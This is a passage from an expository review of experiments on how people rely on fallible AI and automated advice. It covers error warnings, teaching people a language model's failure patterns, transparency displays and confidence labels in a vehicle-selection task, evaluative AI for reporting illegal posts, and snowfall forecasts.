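Vicente and Matute see a more lasting benefit in the third experiment. After the AI advice stopped, people who had received the warning did not make reliably more errors than people who had never had the advice, whereas those who had received the advice without the warning did. But the two AI-assisted groups did not differ reliably from each other at this stage, which weakens the evidence that the warning protected later decisions.

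In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a more demanding warning in personnel selection. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs using a dashboard that rated the applicants' suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

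One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. These participants checked more than the control group and rated their own decisions more highly. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it, but this did not increase checking. People who looked at more of the detailed profiles tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this may be because conscientious people do both.

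People who check more may still follow wrong advice, and Vicente and Matute cite the experiment as evidence that informing people about errors doesn't necessarily stop them from following bad recommendations. The score for decision quality doesn't isolate how people responded to wrong advice, because it counted how many suitable applicants they chose, and the dashboard had rated seven of the ten correctly. The control group's instructions also didn't mention the use of AI or advise people to check everything, so the extra checking may have come more from that advice than from the warning about errors.

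In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), a general instruction to stay sceptical and review every piece of AI advice did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. The 131 participants classified images alone and then again with simulated AI advice that became much less accurate for part of the session. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, Peters says the instruction had "hardly any impact" on how people used the advice.

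The tasks probably explain some of this disagreement. In the tissue task, people working alone were almost always right, so someone who became suspicious only had to look at the image again. That may be why the warnings sometimes reduced errors without making people noticeably worse on images where the AI was right. Many of Peters and Scharlau's participants couldn't find the right answer by looking again, so suspicion was of little use to them. In pilot tests of the shape task, some people never worked out the rule, and some could barely tell real faces from fake ones.

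This doesn't explain why the same warning worked in one tissue experiment but not the next. A specific notice might have worked better, and the task would suit a test of one. Researchers could tell one group that the AI makes mistakes when dark cells are only slightly more common than light ones, and give another group the general warning. So far, the case for specific notices depends on comparing experiments that differ in task and participants as well as in what people learned about the aid.

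### Teaching people a language model's failure patterns

Finding a language model's specific weaknesses, so that they can be described to users, is itself a research problem. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used an automated method to find groups of cases where an AI often went wrong, described each group in words and taught people the descriptions. The lessons improved people's accuracy when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam-style questions with help from a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the lessons had failed with the language model in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

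Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

A pattern has low coverage if it fits too few cases to matter. It has a low error ratio if the model is usually right on those cases, so a warning would mostly put people off good advice. The researchers set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model is wrong on at least one in three of the cases that fit the pattern.

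They found patterns that met this standard, so the earlier attempt did not fail for lack of patterns to teach. Automated methods had more trouble finding them. One method asked a language model to describe what the errors had in common and came close to recovering the known patterns, but the method from the 2023 attempt did not. People in that study may therefore have learned inaccurate descriptions of where the model fails.

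Stringham and colleagues also tested lessons on the patterns in a user study. The lessons made people better at predicting when the model would be wrong, but did not make people working with the model more accurate. The researchers point out that someone may rightly decide not to use the model for a question and still be unable to answer it.

They conclude that predicting errors is the better measure of whether the teaching works. That is fair if the aim is to measure what people have learned, but predicting errors doesn't measure protection, which depends on people getting the error cases right. Rejecting a wrong answer could still be valuable where the person can pass the question to somebody else.

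Advance notice therefore seems to help only if people can recognise the conditions in which the aid fails and have some way to do better once they recognise them. In Rieger and colleagues' task, people who knew the AI's weakness performed better when it was wrong. The language-model lessons described a condition people could recognise but did not help them find the answer. In the tissue task, people could easily have found the answer themselves, but the warnings were general, so they still had to spot the AI's errors.

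### Errors that the notice leaves out

People who are told where an aid fails may also assume that it is safe everywhere else. That assumption was correct in the fog example. But if the aid also made occasional mistakes in clear weather, people warned about fog might check clear-weather cases less than before.

How much this matters depends on the notice's coverage. Let q be the share of errors that the notice describes, G the rise in accuracy on those errors and L the fall in accuracy on the others. Then:

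protective effect = qG − (1 − q)L

Stringham and colleagues' results suggest how small q can be. For the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, the patterns worth teaching covered 36.7% of errors on health questions. For GPT-4o, the one qualifying pattern on a set of school mathematics problems covered 11.2%. Suppose a notice raises accuracy on the errors it describes by 30 percentage points. With 36.7% coverage, a drop in accuracy of about 17 points on the remaining errors would cancel the benefit, and with 11.2% coverage, a drop of less than 4 points would.

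Broader notices can come close to general warnings. On university and school mathematics questions from the same exam-style test, every subject met the standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the patterns covered all of its errors. But listing every subject amounts to telling people not to use the model for mathematics.

These experiments don't establish how large L is in practice. Rieger and colleagues found an advantage when the AI erred, but that result doesn't show what would happen if the aid had a second, undisclosed weakness. Testing this would require an aid with two kinds of error and a notice that mentions only one. Researchers could then compare how often people catch the unmentioned kind with and without the notice.

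The tissue experiments offer a little indirect evidence on whether warnings also make people more cautious in new cases. After the AI advice stopped, participants saw some images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, people who had received a warning were about as likely as the others to classify these images the way the AI had classified similar ones. The warnings had reduced copying of the AI's known mistake, but they did not clearly reduce the AI's influence on unfamiliar cases.

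Feedback could help people discover weaknesses that nobody has told them about. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a reanalysis of 74 studies, linked explanations to better joint results when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and to worse results when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. Feedback was not enough for the students in the first ship experiment, who received a score after every case and still followed more than two-thirds of Caskade's wrong recommendations.

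## Control-task experiments that show the aid's calculations case by case

Someone who knows roughly where an aid fails still has to judge whether each recommendation is wrong, and seeing the aid's calculations should help. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested displays of these calculations in a series of experiments, mostly using versions of the vehicle task introduced earlier. The displays made people more willing to accept correct advice but did little to help them reject wrong advice.

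### The uninhabited-vehicle task

On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle is scored on how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will use, with lower scores being better. Another window shows how much each score counts on that mission. If the weights are 80%, 10% and 10%, the participant can look at only one score, but if they are 45%, 45% and 10%, two scores matter and the vehicles may each be better on one.

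The map also shows four environmental factors, such as rain or traffic. A factor matters only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's path. A letter and number beside the symbol show which score it changes and by how much. The Recommender calculates the adjusted scores and offers one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses Plan B, usually within 25 to 60 seconds, and then learns which plan was right.

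The low-transparency display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. The high-transparency display adds the bar graphs described earlier, with the amount the Recommender added or subtracted for each factor and a mark on the vehicle it rated better on each score. Some experiments use a medium version that shows the Recommender's final scores without the calculations behind them.

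### A mission in which the aid misses the rain

Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight, and there is rain on vehicle 1's path. The numbers are invented, but the Recommender makes this mistake in the experiments.

| Arrival time | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score on the map | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Effect of rain, also on the map | +10 minutes | none |
| Correct score | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
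| Score in the Recommender's graph | 30 minutes, with no rain symbol | 36 minutes |

The Recommender offers vehicle 1 as Plan A because its calculation omits the rain. A participant with the low-transparency display sees this advice and the map, and can find the mistake only by doing the calculation themselves. The high-transparency display adds a 30-minute bar for vehicle 1, with a green border marking it as the better vehicle and no rain symbol above it. A participant who compares the bar with the map can see that the Recommender omitted the rain.

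The Recommender can also account for the rain but add the wrong amount of time, such as 4 minutes instead of 10. The symbol is then in the right place, so the participant has to compare the numbers to find the mistake.

Finding a mistake isn't enough to choose the right plan either, because the participant has to redo the sum to see whether the mistake changes the answer. If the rain added only 3 minutes, the Recommender would be wrong to leave it out, but vehicle 1 would still arrive first. The researchers included harmless mistakes like this so that participants could not choose Plan B whenever something looked odd.

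This makes the display less useful for catching errors than it looks. To notice that a symbol is missing, people have to go through the map and pick out the factors that matter. In the terms of the cost-benefit model, checking the explanation takes nearly as much effort as solving the mission alone. But when the advice is right, the graph shows the correct arithmetic, and people can use it to reassure themselves quickly. The design alone gives some reason to expect the display to help more when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

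### Better use of right advice

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues fits that expectation closely. They gave 131 students 100 missions with each display, in varying order, and a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. They told the students in training that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable". About half the students also saw a label showing its confidence in each recommendation.

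| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence labels | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| High transparency, no confidence labels | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| Low transparency, confidence labels | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| High transparency, confidence labels | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

Averaged over the two groups, the hit rate rose from about 86% to 91%, while the correct rejection rate went from 72% to 73%, a difference well within chance. (One table in the paper prints the two average hit rates the wrong way round, but the statistical tests and the other tables agree on the order given here.) The accuracy formula from earlier shows where the overall gain came from:

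low transparency: 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 82.5%

high transparency: 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 86.5%

Of the 4-point gain, 3.75 points come from accepting more right advice and 0.25 from rejecting more wrong advice. The overall figures don't show this split. They show only that the display worked in the sense that students using the high-transparency version scored 86.5%, higher than the Recommender on its own (75%) and their own unaided practice (about 83%).

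The students still seem to have done worse than unaided on the missions where the Recommender was wrong. If those missions were about as hard as the practice ones, the automation-induced loss was roughly 11 points with the low-transparency display and 10 with the high. The true loss may be larger, because the practice missions came first, when students were least skilled. It may also be smaller, because the Recommender can be wrong only on missions where some factor changes the answer, and those may be harder than average.

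The rise in d′ shows that students became better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became more willing to agree, which nearly cancelled the benefit when the advice was wrong. Under the signal detection model, if students had gained the same sensitivity but kept the cut-off they used with the low-transparency display, they would have accepted about 89% of right advice and rejected about 77% of wrong advice. By this estimate, the gain in sensitivity alone would have raised their rejection of wrong advice by about 5 points, but their greater willingness to agree reduced that gain by about 4 points.

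The students may have been sensible to lean towards agreeing, since three-quarters of the advice was right and the feedback after every mission rewarded them for it. With the high-transparency display, they also made correct decisions about a second faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the Recommender more. A designer who judged the display only by speed, workload, trust and overall accuracy would find nothing wrong.

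### Confidence labels moved reliance without improving it

A confidence label might solve part of this problem by telling people when to look closely at the graphs. Tatasciore and colleagues trained students to read "highly confident" as a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" as a 60% chance. These figures were accurate. In each set of 100 missions, the program was wrong on 5 of the 50 recommendations labelled "highly confident" and 20 of the 50 labelled "somewhat confident".

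Students agreed with the program more readily when it was labelled highly confident. They then accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice, compared with 87% and 74% when it was labelled somewhat confident. But d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about the same for both labels, so the labels changed how readily students agreed without making them better at spotting errors. Overall, students who saw labels did no better or worse than those who didn't.

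Wrong advice did the most damage when it was labelled "highly confident". Students without labels rejected about 73% of wrong advice. A label of "somewhat confident" raised that rate by only a point or two, while "highly confident" lowered it by about 8 points. The two effects balanced out because the program labelled its errors "somewhat confident" four times as often as "highly confident". An aid that often gave wrong advice with high confidence would leave its users worse off, and Tatasciore and colleagues warn of cases where the aid lacks some piece of information and so has no basis for reporting lower confidence.

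Students would have done slightly better if they had accepted every highly confident recommendation without checking it. They would have been right 90% of the time, rather than about 88%. On the other half of the missions, they were right about 82% of the time, roughly the same as when practicing alone.

The researchers mainly wanted to test the combination of labels and graphs. They thought students would turn to the graphs when the program's confidence was low, so the high-transparency display would help most in those cases. They found no sign of this. When the program was somewhat confident, students rejected 74% of wrong advice with the low-transparency display and 75% with the high-transparency display.

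Results from other tasks are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues report that McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a continually updated confidence display for an aid that advised on ice forming in flight. These pilots followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. When the aid's confidence was low, it was right just 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting such advice, and some said they did. In the vehicle task, even low-confidence advice was right more often than not. Bartlett and McCarley tried several formats, including percentages and odds, in a task where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and none improved people's use of the aid. These results and the ship experiment described earlier suggest that confidence scores protect people mainly when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong, which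 is rarely true of aids that people would want to use.

### The more reliable the aid, the less the display seems to protect

According to the attention account, people will stop reading explanations from an aid that is nearly always right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) split 193 people into four groups, which used either a 65% or a 90% reliable Recommender with either the medium- or the high-transparency display. Participants did not learn the exact reliability, but the instructions told half of them to expect fairly common errors and the other half to expect occasional ones.

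Participants also had to judge, on every mission, whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting a right recommendation counted as a hit only if the participant also got this second judgement right. This measure is stricter than the usual one and makes it harder to score well by agreeing without checking.

The high-transparency display clearly reduced underreliance. With the medium display, people had a lower hit rate when the aid was unreliable than when it was reliable. With the high-transparency display, the hit rate did not differ reliably between the two aids, presumably because people could see that a recommendation was sound even when the aid had a poor record.

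The high-transparency display was less successful against overreliance. Among people who saw it, the correct rejection rate was 76% with the unreliable aid and 65% with the reliable one. With the reliable aid, the rate was about 2 points higher on the medium display, at 67%, so the extra information gave effectively no protection.

The evidence from this experiment is weaker than Tatasciore and colleagues suggest in their later paper, where they describe it as showing that transparency improved the rejection of wrong advice from the unreliable aid. The 2023 analysis compared the two aids within each display and found a statistically reliable difference only with the high-transparency display. That comparison doesn't show whether transparency helped more with one aid than with the other, and the test of that was not statistically significant (p = .12). The reliable aid also gave each person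 at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, so a single decision could change someone's correct rejection rate by 8 percentage points or more. An earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles, summarised in the 2023 paper, compared aids that were 70% and 90% reliable and found that the effect of transparency did not depend on reliability.

Still, both the cost-benefit and attention accounts predict the direction of this result. When an aid's error rate falls from 35% to 10%, the expected value of a check falls by more than two-thirds, while the effort of checking stays the same. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the more reliable aid scrutinised the graphs less, and decisions were indeed fastest when reliability and transparency were both high. But they accept that their data can't distinguish people who didn't look from people who looked and didn't understand.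 To tell them apart, they suggest tracking people's eyes or covering the information until people uncover it.

### The same information without a recommendation

If a recommendation discourages people from examining the information beside it, removing the recommendation might help. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. A third had no extra information, a third had the medium-transparency display, and a third had the high-transparency display. The system recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time.

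The students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without them. Extra information improved accuracy when students had recommendations but made no reliable difference when they didn't, although the researchers had predicted it would help more without recommendations. But these results come from separate comparisons, and a direct test did not show that the benefit depended on having a recommendation (p = .28).

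The students who had extra information also judged after each mission whether it was accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they have to decide unaided. The difference was statistically reliable, but one percentage point is too small to explain much of the overreliance in this task.

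The high scores themselves may be more informative. The information was faulty on about a third of the missions, including some where the recommended vehicle was still the right one. Even if every wrong judgement was a missed fault, students noticed at least about four-fifths of the faults. So people can find most of the mistakes in these displays when they are asked to look for them every time and told afterwards whether they were right.

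Harmful and harmless faults were about equally common in this experiment, so a student who rejected the advice after spotting a fault would be right only about half the time. The students would therefore not necessarily reject four-fifths of the wrong recommendations. Some of the overreliance in these experiments may come from people who notice a fault but misjudge whether it matters.

### Stakes, choice and reminders to check

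The cost-benefit account predicts that people will check advice more when a mistake has worse consequences. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* by penalizing errors more heavily on some missions than on others. They also gave participants a calculator for checking the advice and charged a small financial penalty for using it.

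Participants used the calculator more on high-risk missions and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload. More transparency led them to use the calculator less but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. Seeing the aid's working may have reduced their need for a calculator, but if the display had been a good substitute that also exposed errors people would otherwise have missed, accuracy should have risen. Judging by overall accuracy, participants replaced one way of checking with another and saved some time.

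In a later experiment, the first of two on letting people choose their own level of transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) raised the stakes with a bonus in the same way but found no effect on how much wrong advice their 73 students rejected. The students had no calculator, so higher stakes could not encourage them to check the advice separately.

The experiments let students call up the high-transparency display on any mission, without penalty or delay, on the theory that people who ask for information are more likely to read it. Students did so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, which had 88 participants. About a sixth of the students in the first experiment and a quarter in the second never asked for it. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time.

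In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty beforehand. The missions on which they asked for the fuller display had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for those on which they did without it. This suggests that people wanted help when they were unsure of their own ability. To protect themselves from wrong advice, though, people need to look closely when the aid is likely to be wrong, and a mission that seems easy gives them little reason to suspect it.

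With the fixed displays in these two experiments, the hit rate was again higher with high transparency than with low, and the correct rejection rate did not reliably change. In the first experiment, the correct rejection rate was highest with the low-transparency display and lowest with the high-transparency display, although the differences could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined six of their experiments that used this task, they again found a higher hit rate with high transparency and no gain in correct rejections.

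In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message when their trust in the aid was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their use of the advice or add to the benefit of the high-transparency display. It was better timed than the general warnings in the tissue and image experiments, but like them, it did not specify what to look for.

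### Bhaskara and colleagues found fewer correct rejections

So far, showing the aid's calculations has done little to help people when the aid is wrong, but it hasn't clearly hurt them. Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*, found a worse result in a related task. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency made people readier to agree with the aid, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity. Because sensitivity fell, a greater readiness to agree can't fully explain the lower correct rejection rate.

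The persuasion account predicts fewer correct rejections, and a hard-to-use display could explain the loss of sensitivity. Gegoff and colleagues argue that people decided faster with more transparency in their experiments, but not in some other vehicle experiments, because their displays take less effort to read than the text and complex graphics used in those others. Ease of reading might also affect errors. Someone who can't easily follow an explanation may get no help from its content and still take its presence as a sign that the advice is good. An experiment that varied only the format of the information would test this.

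By contrast, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes an experiment in which people with more transparency accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Displays of an aid's reasoning can therefore help, hurt or make no difference when the aid is wrong. The Western Australian results carry extra weight because the same pattern has recurred, but they come from one research group and closely related versions of one task.

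Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), asked whether more transparency could offset the harm that time pressure does to people's use of an aid. According to the group's later papers, it offset neither that harm nor the harm from doing a second task at the same time. This weakens the case for transparency as a safeguard, since people under pressure are least able to work out the answer for themselves.

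### Students, two options and instant feedback

Several features of the vehicle task limit how far its results apply elsewhere, and they don't all push in the same direction.

Someone guessing between two vehicles would be right half the time, so a correct rejection rate of 73% is less impressive than it sounds. An operator with twenty possible plans, or with no plan prepared except the aid's, could correctly reject the advice and then do something worse. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well people in such jobs would perform when the aid is wrong.

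Participants also learned after each mission whether the Recommender had been right, so they could track its reliability and had repeated chances to connect a missing symbol with a bad outcome. Gegoff and colleagues note that operators may not get such immediate feedback in practice. If people learn to recognise faults from feedback, displays of this kind should protect them less without it. But participants may also have learned that agreeing with the Recommender was usually right, in which case removing the feedback could make them more cautious. These experiments all kept the feedback, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

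Most of the participants were students of about 20 who had practised for only 20 missions, and they were still improving during the experiments. In the second study of self-chosen transparency, students who used the high-transparency display in their first block of missions were no better at telling right advice from wrong than those who started with the low-transparency display. In the third and last block, the students using the high-transparency display were better at this than those using the low-transparency one. People may need an hour or more to learn to use the graphs. Operators who use them for months might learn to spot a missing symbol at a glance, or they might stop checking for one.

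The aids also gave wrong advice much more often than most systems people would agree to work with. Even the "highly reliable" aid was wrong or partly wrong on a tenth of missions. If people check less as errors become rarer, they could reject a smaller share of the wrong advice from a good commercial system than participants did in any of these experiments.

### Nuclear control rooms

Experiments with trained operators can address some of these doubts, though they seldom measure the same thing. *Human performance benefits of the automation transparency design principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three studies in which licensed nuclear power plant crews worked in a control-room simulator. Some of the automation controlled individual plant components, and some carried out operating procedures, which had many steps and affected more of the crew's work. Transparency had different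 effects for the two kinds of automation.

Results were encouraging at the component level, where the review by van de Merwe and colleagues reports faster responses. A component has a narrow job, so a display can show what the automation is doing to it without changing the crew's own work much. Automation that runs a procedure takes over part of that work. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude that making a whole work system transparent can change operators' roles, how tasks are divided and how the team cooperates, with unexpected effects on performance. It is then hard to tell how much of any change in performance comes from the information itself.

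Students in the vehicle task must answer each proposal before they can do anything else, whereas control-room operators mostly supervise automation that is already acting and have to notice for themselves when something needs their attention. Missing a fault is therefore closer to an error of omission than to accepting bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues count the nuclear studies among several with experts, including others on ship navigation and the supervision of automated driving, that generally support transparency. This is good evidence that the benefits of transparency extend beyond students. But responding faster when a component malfunctions does not show that a crew would overrule automation that recommended the wrong action, and that ability barely improved in the vehicle experiments.

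## Experiments that vary the kind of wrong advice

In the vehicle task, the Recommender gave wrong advice because it missed or miscalculated an environmental factor. Other aids make different kinds of errors, and an explanation that exposes one kind may not expose another. Four differences between errors seem likely to affect whether an explanation helps.

| Difference | Example | Why it could matter |
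|---|---|---|
| Plausible or absurd | An aid files a racist post under a closely related law, or under a law on forged data | People can often reject absurd advice without help |
| Exposed or hidden by the displayed data | The weather data point to more snow than the forecast does, or they agree with the wrong forecast | People can find a mistake only if the data conflict with the advice |
| Wrong rejection or wrong approval | An aid turns down a promising proposal, or passes a weak one | Reasons against a proposal may persuade people more than reasons for it |
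| Miss or false alarm | An aid overlooks a tumour, or marks healthy tissue | An aid that marks nothing may have nothing to explain |

These differences can overlap. For example, a forecast that misses a snowstorm may still be plausible, and the weather data beside it may or may not show that something is wrong.

### Plausible and absurd errors in reports of illegal posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. Giving that explanation is hard for people without legal training. Facebook's form for Germany, for example, lists more than 20 legal provisions. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI help with this task on 450 online participants in Germany.

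Each participant looked through 12 invented social media posts, 2 of which were illegal, and chose the provision that each illegal post violated. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of three versions of the reporting form. One version had no AI help, one highlighted a single provision with a short rationale, and one gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, had proposed the third approach in 2023 under the name evaluative AI. In his proposal, an aid should help people weigh their options without recommending one.

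People with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The wrong advice was a near miss, overbroad or out of scope. For a post that incited hatred against foreigners, near-miss advice pointed to the law against public incitement to crime, overbroad advice to the law on insults or religious defamation, and out-of-scope advice to a law on private images or forged data.

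Both AI versions made the same mistake on a given post. In the evaluative version, the wrong provision had the stronger supporting arguments, and many alternatives had only minimal or placeholder text.

Sekwenz and colleagues report the differences between error types as odds ratios. The last three rows below show approximate percentages calculated from those ratios, ignoring small differences between posts.

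| AI help | Correct with one recommendation and a rationale | Correct with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong (all types) | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |

The estimates for evaluative AI average within a percentage point of the reported 74%, so they are probably close. The estimates suggest that people given a single recommendation did badly mainly when the wrong law was believable. With evaluative AI, people did about equally well whatever the type of error.

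The estimated benefit of evaluative AI was largest for near misses, where it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11 (95% confidence interval about 4 to 28). The estimated benefit was smaller for overbroad errors, but the difference was not statistically significant, whether the analysis used only answers given with wrong help (p = .165) or also included each person's answer with correct help (p = .232). With only about 50 people per group for each error type, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

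Evaluative AI may not have helped with out-of-scope errors. Sekwenz and colleagues write that it had an advantage for every type of error, but their odds ratios imply that people did slightly worse with it on this type. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. People presumably needed little help to see that a hateful post has nothing to do with forged data.

### What the arguments for and against may have done

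The experiment can't show that single explanations mislead people or that balanced ones protect them, because nobody received a recommendation without a rationale. The 28-point difference is between two aids that both gave reasons, so it isn't a protective effect as defined earlier. People given a highlighted provision and no rationale might have done as badly as those given a single explanation, or even worse.

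The highlighting could explain much of the difference. A person in a hurry could accept the highlighted provision, while a person with evaluative AI had to choose one. Evaluative AI also gave its wrong advice less plainly, since it only implied which provision was best. Vaguer advice should be easier to ignore, whether right or wrong.

The reasons participants gave for their decisions are at least consistent with this. Participants had to write down why each post was illegal, and two trained coders rated these reasons. If the arguments had made people think harder about the law, the reasons might have improved, but the ratings did not differ reliably between groups. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the form already made everyone identify the relevant legal elements, which would leave less room for improvement.

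The automation-induced loss, which is the accuracy people lost by following wrong help, is also unknown. Sekwenz and colleagues could have measured it by comparing the other groups' accuracy with the unaided group's, but they compare them only on the quality of the written reasons.

Evaluative AI had some costs when the AI was right. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower than with a single recommendation, which could be chance, although the researchers could not rule out a real drop of more than 5 points. The median decision also took 236 seconds instead of 204. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right, r:

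single recommendation: 0.867r + 0.460(1 − r)

evaluative AI: 0.820r + 0.740(1 − r)

If these rates held for other aids, evaluative AI would give higher overall accuracy when the aid is right less than about 86% of the time (r < 0.86), and lower accuracy when it is right more often. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using evaluative AI selectively, for instance when the AI's confidence is low.

These rates might change with longer use, though. Each person saw only two pieces of relevant advice, one of them wrong, so they had no time to get used to an aid that is usually right. According to the attention account, people might eventually stop reading the arguments, just as they stop reading other explanations.

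Earlier tests of evaluative AI give some reason to expect this. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that giving people evidence for and against each option did not significantly improve their decisions, and that participants engaged little with the evidence. Unlike the study of illegal posts, that experiment also included people with no AI and people who received both a recommendation and the evidence.

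*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) gives more reason to think that people read the evidence. Participants who rated house prices used it more often when they could explore different answers than when they received a recommendation. But people with a recommendation could also catch mistakes by looking at the house itself. One rejected the aid's rating because it did not account for the building's age. A list of competing arguments helped more with the legal task, perhaps because most people know that age affects a house's price, but few know how incitement to crime differs from incitement to hatred.

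### Snowfall forecasts with misleading or revealing data

An explanation can help people find a mistake only if it contains some sign of the mistake. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis, comes close to testing this directly. Students advised an imaginary school on whether to close for snow. The school was supposed to close if at least 6 inches fell, and a forecasting program predicted the amount. After each decision, the students learned how much snow had fallen.

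Each student saw 20 forecasts, 10 of them with the weather data behind the prediction. Icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure turned red if the reading pointed to heavy snow, and a map showed whether the storm was heading for the school. The program was right 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. A forecast counted as wrong only if it led to the wrong decision. A prediction of 4 inches was wrong if 6 fell, but a prediction of 1 inch did not count as wrong if 2 fell.

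In the first experiment (208 participants), the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This represents an aid that processes its data correctly but still fails because the weather is hard to predict. In the second (163 participants), the data agreed with the snow that actually fell, as if the program had miscalculated, so students could in principle find the mistake.

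When the data agreed with wrong forecasts, students followed the forecasts about as often as they did without the data, but made fewer correct decisions. When the data exposed mistakes, students followed fewer forecasts, but their overall accuracy did not reliably change.

The second result looks like a failure of transparency, but overall accuracy hides what happened on the error cases. Short does not report the hit rate, H, or the correct rejection rate, C. Both can be worked out from the earlier formula for overall accuracy, A, and a matching one for the share of forecasts that people followed, D:

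A = rH + (1 − r)C

D = rH + (1 − r)(1 − C)

Combining these gives:

change in C = (change in A − change in D) ÷ 2(1 − r)

change in H = (change in A + change in D) ÷ 2r

The table applies these formulas to the program that was right 70% of the time. The changes in A and D, in percentage points, are rough estimates from the coefficients in Short's statistical models.

| Effect of showing the data | Data agreed with wrong forecasts | Data exposed wrong forecasts |
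|---|---|---|
| Forecasts followed (D) | about 0 | about −8 |
| Overall accuracy (A) | about −8 | about +2 |
| Right forecasts followed (H) | about −6 | about −4 |
| Wrong forecasts rejected (C) | about −13 | about +17 |

On these estimates, data that exposed mistakes had a protective effect of about 17 points, while data that agreed with the mistakes did harm. Overall accuracy barely changed in the second experiment because students also rejected more of the right forecasts, which were more than twice as common as the wrong ones.

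### Why the snowfall results are uncertain

The comparison between forecasts with and without data has a serious flaw that the thesis does not discuss. Short used different forecasts for the two conditions, and they were not equally hard. Students were especially reluctant to follow a forecast of exactly 6 inches, which makes sense because a slightly smaller amount would have kept the school open. This caution was the right choice more often in the sets without data.

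Suppose a student ignored the weather data, rejected every 6-inch forecast and followed all the others. The lists of forecasts show how this student would have scored:

| Program | Correct without data | Correct with data |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Right 90% of the time | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

The data would seem to have reduced this student's accuracy, even though the student never looked at them. With the less reliable program, the student would also have followed 8 forecasts with data and 9 without. The choice of forecasts could therefore account for some of the lower accuracy in the first experiment and some of the lower reliance in the second.

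Both experiments used the same forecasts, so the flaw should affect them about equally. Comparing them is therefore more informative than either result alone. But different students took part in each, and when Short compared the experiments, neither accuracy (p = .07) nor the share of forecasts followed (p = .33) differed reliably. The results are in the direction expected from Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but they do not establish it.

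The mistakes in the second experiment were also harder to find than they sound. Short designed the displays so that one sign of heavy snow meant 2 to 4 inches, two meant 4 to 6, three meant 6 to 8 and four meant 8 to 10. Two signs could therefore mean either 4 or 6 inches, and the school would open at one of those depths and close at the other. Students didn't know these ranges, and several said the display confused them. A clearer display might have protected them more.

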